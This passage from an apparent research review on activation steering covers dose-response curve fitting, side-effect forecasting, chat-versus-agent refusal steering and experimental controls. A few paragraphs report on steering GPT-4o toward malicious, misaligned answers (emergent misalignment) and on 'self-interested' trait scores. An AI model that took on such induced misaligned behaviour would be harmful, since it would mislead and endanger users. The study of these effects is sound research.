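This is the overlap formula with $W^{\top}r_j$ used to estimate $g_B$. It can give different values for the effect of steering $i$ on $j$ and the effect of steering $j$ on $i$, because it represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the affected one by a probe.

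The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it forecast to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, but this was higher than the 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosines. Using the actual change in activations instead of $W$ improved the forecasts little, so most of the error probably comes from the probes.

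The method was less useful for predicting the size of a side effect, which depended mainly on the affected behaviour. In the overlap account, behaviours that shift easily have a long $g_B$, so even a small overlap changes them noticeably. Averaging how much each behaviour had moved under other vectors identified the largest effects better, but this requires steering experiments, which the forecast is meant to avoid.

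### When an off-target shift is an error

Whether a shift in an untargeted trait is an error depends on what the researcher wants the steered model to represent. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), which relates models' personality scores to their performance, treats the Big Five as statistically independent. On that view, any such shift is an error. Blas and colleagues instead cite a consensus that the traits are correlated, so a model that imitates a typical extravert should also differ from an introvert in other traits.

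A correlation in people also implies a size for the expected shift. If traits A and B have a correlation of $\rho$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, people who score $\Delta_A$ higher on A score on average

$$\Delta_B = \rho\,\frac{s_B}{s_A}\,\Delta_A$$

higher on B. With a correlation of 0.3 and equal standard deviations, a 3-point rise in extraversion should come with a 0.9-point rise in the other trait. No change at all would be unusual for a person, but so would a rise of 3 points. In Llama, the average off-target shift was about 70% of the target shift after the vectors were perpendicular. To match that, the Big Five would need correlations of around 0.7 in people, and there would be little reason to treat them as five separate traits.

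This calculation describes selecting people who score high on a trait, which differs from changing that trait in one person. Extraverts may be more open on average because the two traits share a cause, in which case making someone more extraverted need not make them more open. Vectors that contrast high- and low-scoring characters, as Frising and Balcells's do, will tend to include such correlated differences. This is useful for simulating realistic people. But if a researcher steers extraversion to find out how it affects risk-taking, even a human-like shift in neuroticism is a problem, because either trait could explain the result.

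## Fitting and comparing dose-response curves

Which of two vectors appears stronger can depend on the coefficient at which they are compared. Comparing curves fitted over a range of coefficients is safer, because it separates how far steering can move the score from how much steering that takes.

### The four-parameter curve

Pharmacologists usually describe a dose-response curve with a four-parameter logistic function. For steering, we can write it as

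$$y(\alpha) = F + \frac{C-F}{1+e^{-k(\alpha-m)}}$$

The floor $F$ and the ceiling $C$ are the scores the curve approaches at low and high coefficients. The midpoint dose $m$ is the coefficient where the score is halfway between them, and $k$ is the steepness. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the curve is the S-curve for a two-option item, where $k = b$ and $m = -a/b$. A low midpoint can therefore mean that the vector is strong, or that the model was already close to the target answer without steering.

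Drug studies use the logarithm of the dose instead. The version in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, a paper on choosing doses, is equivalent to

$$y(\alpha) = F + \frac{C-F}{1+(m/\alpha)^{h}}$$

where $h$ is the steepness. Here the response at a dose of zero is always the floor, which makes sense for a drug. The first version suits steering better, because coefficients can be negative and an unsteered model can start anywhere on the curve. If it starts halfway up, the midpoint dose is zero, and only negative coefficients can reveal the floor.

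The midpoint dose produces half of the fitted change, which may not correspond to a score of 50%. *On-target inhibition of Cryptosporidium parvum by nitazoxanide (NTZ) and paclitaxel (PTX)* calls this dose the relative EC50 and the dose that achieves a 50% effect the absolute EC50. Suppose one vector raises a trait from 0% to 40% of answers with a midpoint of 2, and another raises it from 0% to 90% with a midpoint of 3. The first has the lower midpoint but never reaches 50%, so comparing the vectors requires the maximum of each curve as well as its midpoint.

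To fit the curve, a researcher looks for the four values that minimise

$$\sum_k \frac{\left(y_k - y(\alpha_k)\right)^2}{s_k^2}$$

where $y_k$ is the measured score at coefficient $\alpha_k$ and $s_k$ is its standard error. Precise scores therefore count for more. Near 0% or 100% the estimated error can shrink to zero, which would give a point infinite weight, so fitting programs often set a minimum error.

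This curve can only rise or only fall. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* lists alternatives, such as the Brain-Cousens curve, whose extra term lets the response rise before it falls. But if a steering score falls because the text has become incoherent, it makes more sense to fit the curve only over the range where the text is coherent.

### Which coefficients to test

| Parameter | Coefficients needed | Problem without them |
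|---|---|---|
| Floor | Several below the rise, often including negative ones | The floor is a guess from the shape of the rise |
| Ceiling | Several above the rise, with coherent output | A high ceiling and a late midpoint fit as well as a low ceiling and an early midpoint |
| Midpoint dose | Some on each side, close to the midpoint | The midpoint could lie anywhere in the gap |
| Steepness | At least two within the rise | Any sufficiently steep curve fits |

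The ceiling is often the hardest parameter to measure, because the model may become incoherent before the score levels off. In an invented example, two curves have a floor of zero and a steepness of 1.5. One has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 4, and the other has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 3.54. At coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, the first gives 0.2%, 1.1% and 4.7%, and the second gives 0.2%, 1.1% and 4.5%. No realistic number of test items would distinguish the curves at these coefficients, yet at a coefficient of 6 they reach 95% and 49%. The ceiling is similarly uncertain for the "self-interested" scores of Feng and colleagues, which were still accelerating at the last coefficient.

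Dose estimates can become much less certain outside the tested range, as one drug trial shows. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* fits a curve to four doses from 0 to 0.1 µg/kg. The 95% interval for the midpoint dose runs from 0.036 to 0.096 µg/kg, so its upper end is less than 3 times its lower end. The interval for steepness runs from 1.08 to 3.96. The dose for 95% of the maximum effect lies beyond the tested range, and the upper end of its interval is 17 times the lower end.

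### Two curves that differ only in position

In a hypothetical example, a researcher uses the same vector in two settings. The probability of the target answer is $\sigma(1.5(\alpha-m))$, with $m = 2$ in the first setting and $m = 4$ in the second.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first setting | 4.7% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Probability, second setting | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
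| Change in second ÷ change in first | – | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the log-odds in both settings. The only difference is that the second setting starts further from the target, at log-odds of −6 instead of −3. A researcher who tested only a coefficient of 2 would conclude that steering is a tenth as effective in the second setting. At 6 it would seem equally effective, and at 8 slightly more effective, because the second setting had more room to rise.

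Fitting a straight line to the probabilities does not solve the problem, because the slope depends on the range of coefficients tested. These are the least-squares slopes when the researcher tests every whole-number coefficient in the range.

| Range | Slope, first setting | Slope, second setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.48 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.124 | 0.156 | 1.26 |

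The longest range includes a long flat section of the first curve, which lowers its slope and reverses the ranking. The steerability slope, which uses log-odds, would be 1.5 in both settings on every range, as long as the log-odds change linearly with the coefficient. The slope alone would not show that the second setting needs twice the coefficient to reach 50%, but reporting the intercept with it would.

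### Chat and agent settings in six models

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), an independent preprint from July, found this pattern in real models. Pinto steered refusal in six models and compared their behaviour on the same 200 tasks in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model reasons in steps and calls simulated tools. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Starling-7B. Two of them appear twice, which makes eight pairs of curves.

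Pinto fitted a pair of curves only if each setting had at least five coefficients that spanned a factor of four and lay on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs from an earlier project met these conditions. In another pair, the whole change happened between coefficients of 4 and 8, with no measurement in between.

A second rule required both midpoints in a pair to be below the coefficient at which the real vector no longer produced a larger difference between the settings than random vectors did. Six pairs passed. The table gives the four in which steering was meant to increase refusal.

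| Model | Midpoint, chat | Midpoint, agent | Agent ÷ chat | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.78 to 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −945 to −806 |

In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, the agent setting reaches the midpoint at less than two thirds of the chat coefficient. In Llama, it reaches the midpoint at a coefficient about a fifth higher than in chat. The shift between settings is 72 times as large in Gemma as in Qwen2.5-7B when measured in raw coefficients, but almost identical as a ratio, which is another reason not to compare raw coefficients between models.

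Pinto then divided the effect of steering in the agent setting by its effect in chat at each coefficient, for five of the six valid pairs (Gemma was added to the study later). In all five, the ratio was below 1 at some coefficients and above 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama, much like in the invented example, and from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio at a single coefficient may not even show the direction of the shift. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a coefficient of 9 and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at 53, with overlapping 95% intervals, although their midpoints moved in opposite directions.

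The settings differ mostly in the dose needed to produce a given response. The fitted ceilings agreed to within 0.013 in all six valid pairs, though they would agree anyway where both curves reach the end of the scale. When models with the same number of parameters were compared, a shift along the dose axis fitted better than a change in height in all five pairs, or in four of the five when the highest coefficients were excluded. The shift was not uniform along the curve in three of the five pairs, where it differed between a quarter and three quarters of the full response. Its estimated size varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula used for the curve, but its direction was much more stable.

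Smaller activation norms cannot explain the results. The residual stream's norm was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting than in chat, so the same coefficient produced a larger change relative to the activations. This would slightly lower the agent midpoint in every model, but the observed shift was larger than that in Qwen2.5-7B and in the opposite direction in Llama.

A difference between the prompts is harder to dismiss. The chat prompt had a line encouraging the model to comply, and the agent prompt did not. If the effects of prompts and steering add in log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found, the model would need more steering to refuse in chat because of this line. That matches the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, but not Llama. An earlier measurement found no clear effect of the line, but it covered only one model and one steering coefficient.

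The evidence for shifts in both directions comes from Llama alone, and the interval for Llama's shift includes zero if the fit leaves out the highest coefficients. An autonomous AI system designed, ran and scored the experiments under Pinto's direction, so an independent replication would be valuable. The argument against single ratios depends less on these details because it follows from the shape of the curves.

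### A shift produced by incoherent output

The largest apparent increase in a midpoint from chat to the agent setting was a fitting error. In OLMo-2-7B, the fitted midpoint for refusal was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent setting. But the measured response in the agent setting rose to nearly 100% at a coefficient of 30, then fell to about zero at 43. The program had fitted a falling curve, so its midpoint marked where the output collapsed instead of where refusal began. The measured response first crossed 50% at a coefficient 3.6 units lower in the agent setting than in chat, so the agent setting needed less steering.

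The scoring made this worse. Pinto dropped incoherent responses before the fit, which left only 2 of the 200 agent responses at a coefficient of 43. The program could not compute a standard error for that point, so it assigned the minimum error, which it otherwise used for very precise points, and the least reliable score received the greatest weight. The rule about midpoints excluded this pair from Pinto's conclusions.

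Requiring the ceiling to be above the floor would prevent such a fit, but it might also hide a real reversal. *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling* (2026) handles a similar problem by fitting each curve twice, once with the expected direction enforced and once with either direction allowed. If the two fits disagreed in a steering experiment, that would be a reason to check whether the outputs are coherent before interpreting the midpoint.

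### Comparing vectors at equal coherence

Doubling a vector's length halves its midpoint in raw coefficients, so these midpoints cannot show which of two vectors is better. It is more useful to compare how much of the trait each vector produces at the same loss of coherence.

*Steer Like the LLM* uses binary search to find the coefficient that produces a target level of coherence. The search starts halfway between 0 and 10. If the responses are more coherent than the target, it continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. The paper then estimates the trait score at the target coherence by interpolating between the nearest results above and below it. This works only if coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises.

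The researchers scored evil, sycophancy and hallucination at two levels of coherence. These are the average scores for three ways of steering the response tokens of Qwen2.5-7B at one layer.

| Method | Trait score at a coherence of 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, same push at every token | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| Trained vector, push varies by token | 85.5 | 58.1 |

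The mean difference gives a higher trait score than the trained vector with a constant push at a coherence of 80, but a clearly lower one at the coherence the model has under prompting. The curves of trait score against coherence therefore cross, so it's best to report trait scores at more than one level of coherence. Average coherence can also hide differences, since an average of 80 could mean that every response is slightly confused, or that four in five are perfect and the rest are gibberish.

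The alternative is to set a limit on incoherence and use the largest strength that stays within it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o, a closed model, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They looked for sparse-autoencoder directions that make the model give malicious or unethical answers. For each of 40 directions, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation and kept the highest one that produced at most 10% incoherent answers.

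This method is simpler, but the vectors may not end up equally coherent. With fixed steps, one vector may stop at 9% incoherence and another at 4% because its next step would exceed the limit. The measured incoherence rate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 3 percentage points for a sample of 100 answers if the true rate is 10%. If the trait score peaks before the limit, a lower strength gives a higher score than the largest permitted one.

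Wang and colleagues chose the 40 directions from 1,000 candidates by testing each at a strength of 0.4. A direction that works only at higher strengths could have failed this first test, for the same reason that the second setting looked weak at a coefficient of 2.

They also replaced incoherent answers with new samples before scoring. This overstates the share of misaligned answers, but the limit on incoherent answers keeps the error small. For example, if 10% of all answers are incoherent and half of the coherent ones are misaligned, the measured share is 50% and the true share is 45%. Without the limit, a model could get a high misalignment score from only a few coherent answers.

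### Controls

Even a well-fitted curve can measure the wrong thing. Each of these controls rules out a specific error.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Matched random vectors at every coefficient | Crediting the vector with an effect that any push of that length would have |
| Both option orders | Mistaking a push toward "A" or toward the first option for a preference |
| Reverse-keyed items | Mistaking a push toward agreement for a change in the trait |
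| Invalid answers in the denominator | Reporting a high score based on the few valid answers left |
| Layer and range fixed on separate items | Choosing settings that fit the test items by chance |
| Uncertainty computed over items | Treating many answers to a few questions as evidence about many questions |

One random vector is not enough for a control. A vector that is no better than random has a one-in-six chance of having a larger effect than all five of five random vectors, and reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19. Pinto used at least five per pair of curves and notes that the largest of their effects overstates the effect of a typical random vector. The largest effect can serve as a threshold, but the average is the better estimate to subtract. Subtracting the random effect before the fit left the conclusions unchanged in five of the eight pairs.

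It is best to average log-odds across the two option orders, and across forward- and reverse-keyed items, so that effects in opposite directions cancel. It is also best to plot each order and each kind of item separately.

DeepSeek's neuroticism scores show why invalid answers belong in the denominator. A score based only on valid answers can still be useful if the share of valid answers appears beside it at every coefficient.

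Choosing the steering layer by its results on the test items can make steering appear to work when it doesn't. If steering has no effect at any of 20 layers, and each measured change has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, the best layer will still show a gain of about 9 points on average. Measuring that layer again on new items removes the bias. *Steer Like the LLM* tunes its settings on two separate traits, apathy and humour, and leaves them out of the final comparison. The range of steering coefficients should also be chosen without using the test results. Pinto fixed the coefficients for each model before measuring any agent responses.

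The uncertainty in a measured change should reflect the number of items, not the number of answers. Suppose a researcher samples 20 answers to each of 50 items, with and without steering, and about half the answers match the target. Treating the 1,000 answers in each condition as independent gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the change. If the measured change varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error over items is $30/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4 points.

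Researchers usually use the bootstrap to estimate a 95% interval for a midpoint. Thousands of times, they draw a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refit the curves. The middle 95% of the resulting midpoints is the interval. It reflects how much the midpoint might vary with other items of the same kind, but not with other models. For conclusions across models, Pinto counts each model once, however many curves it contributes.
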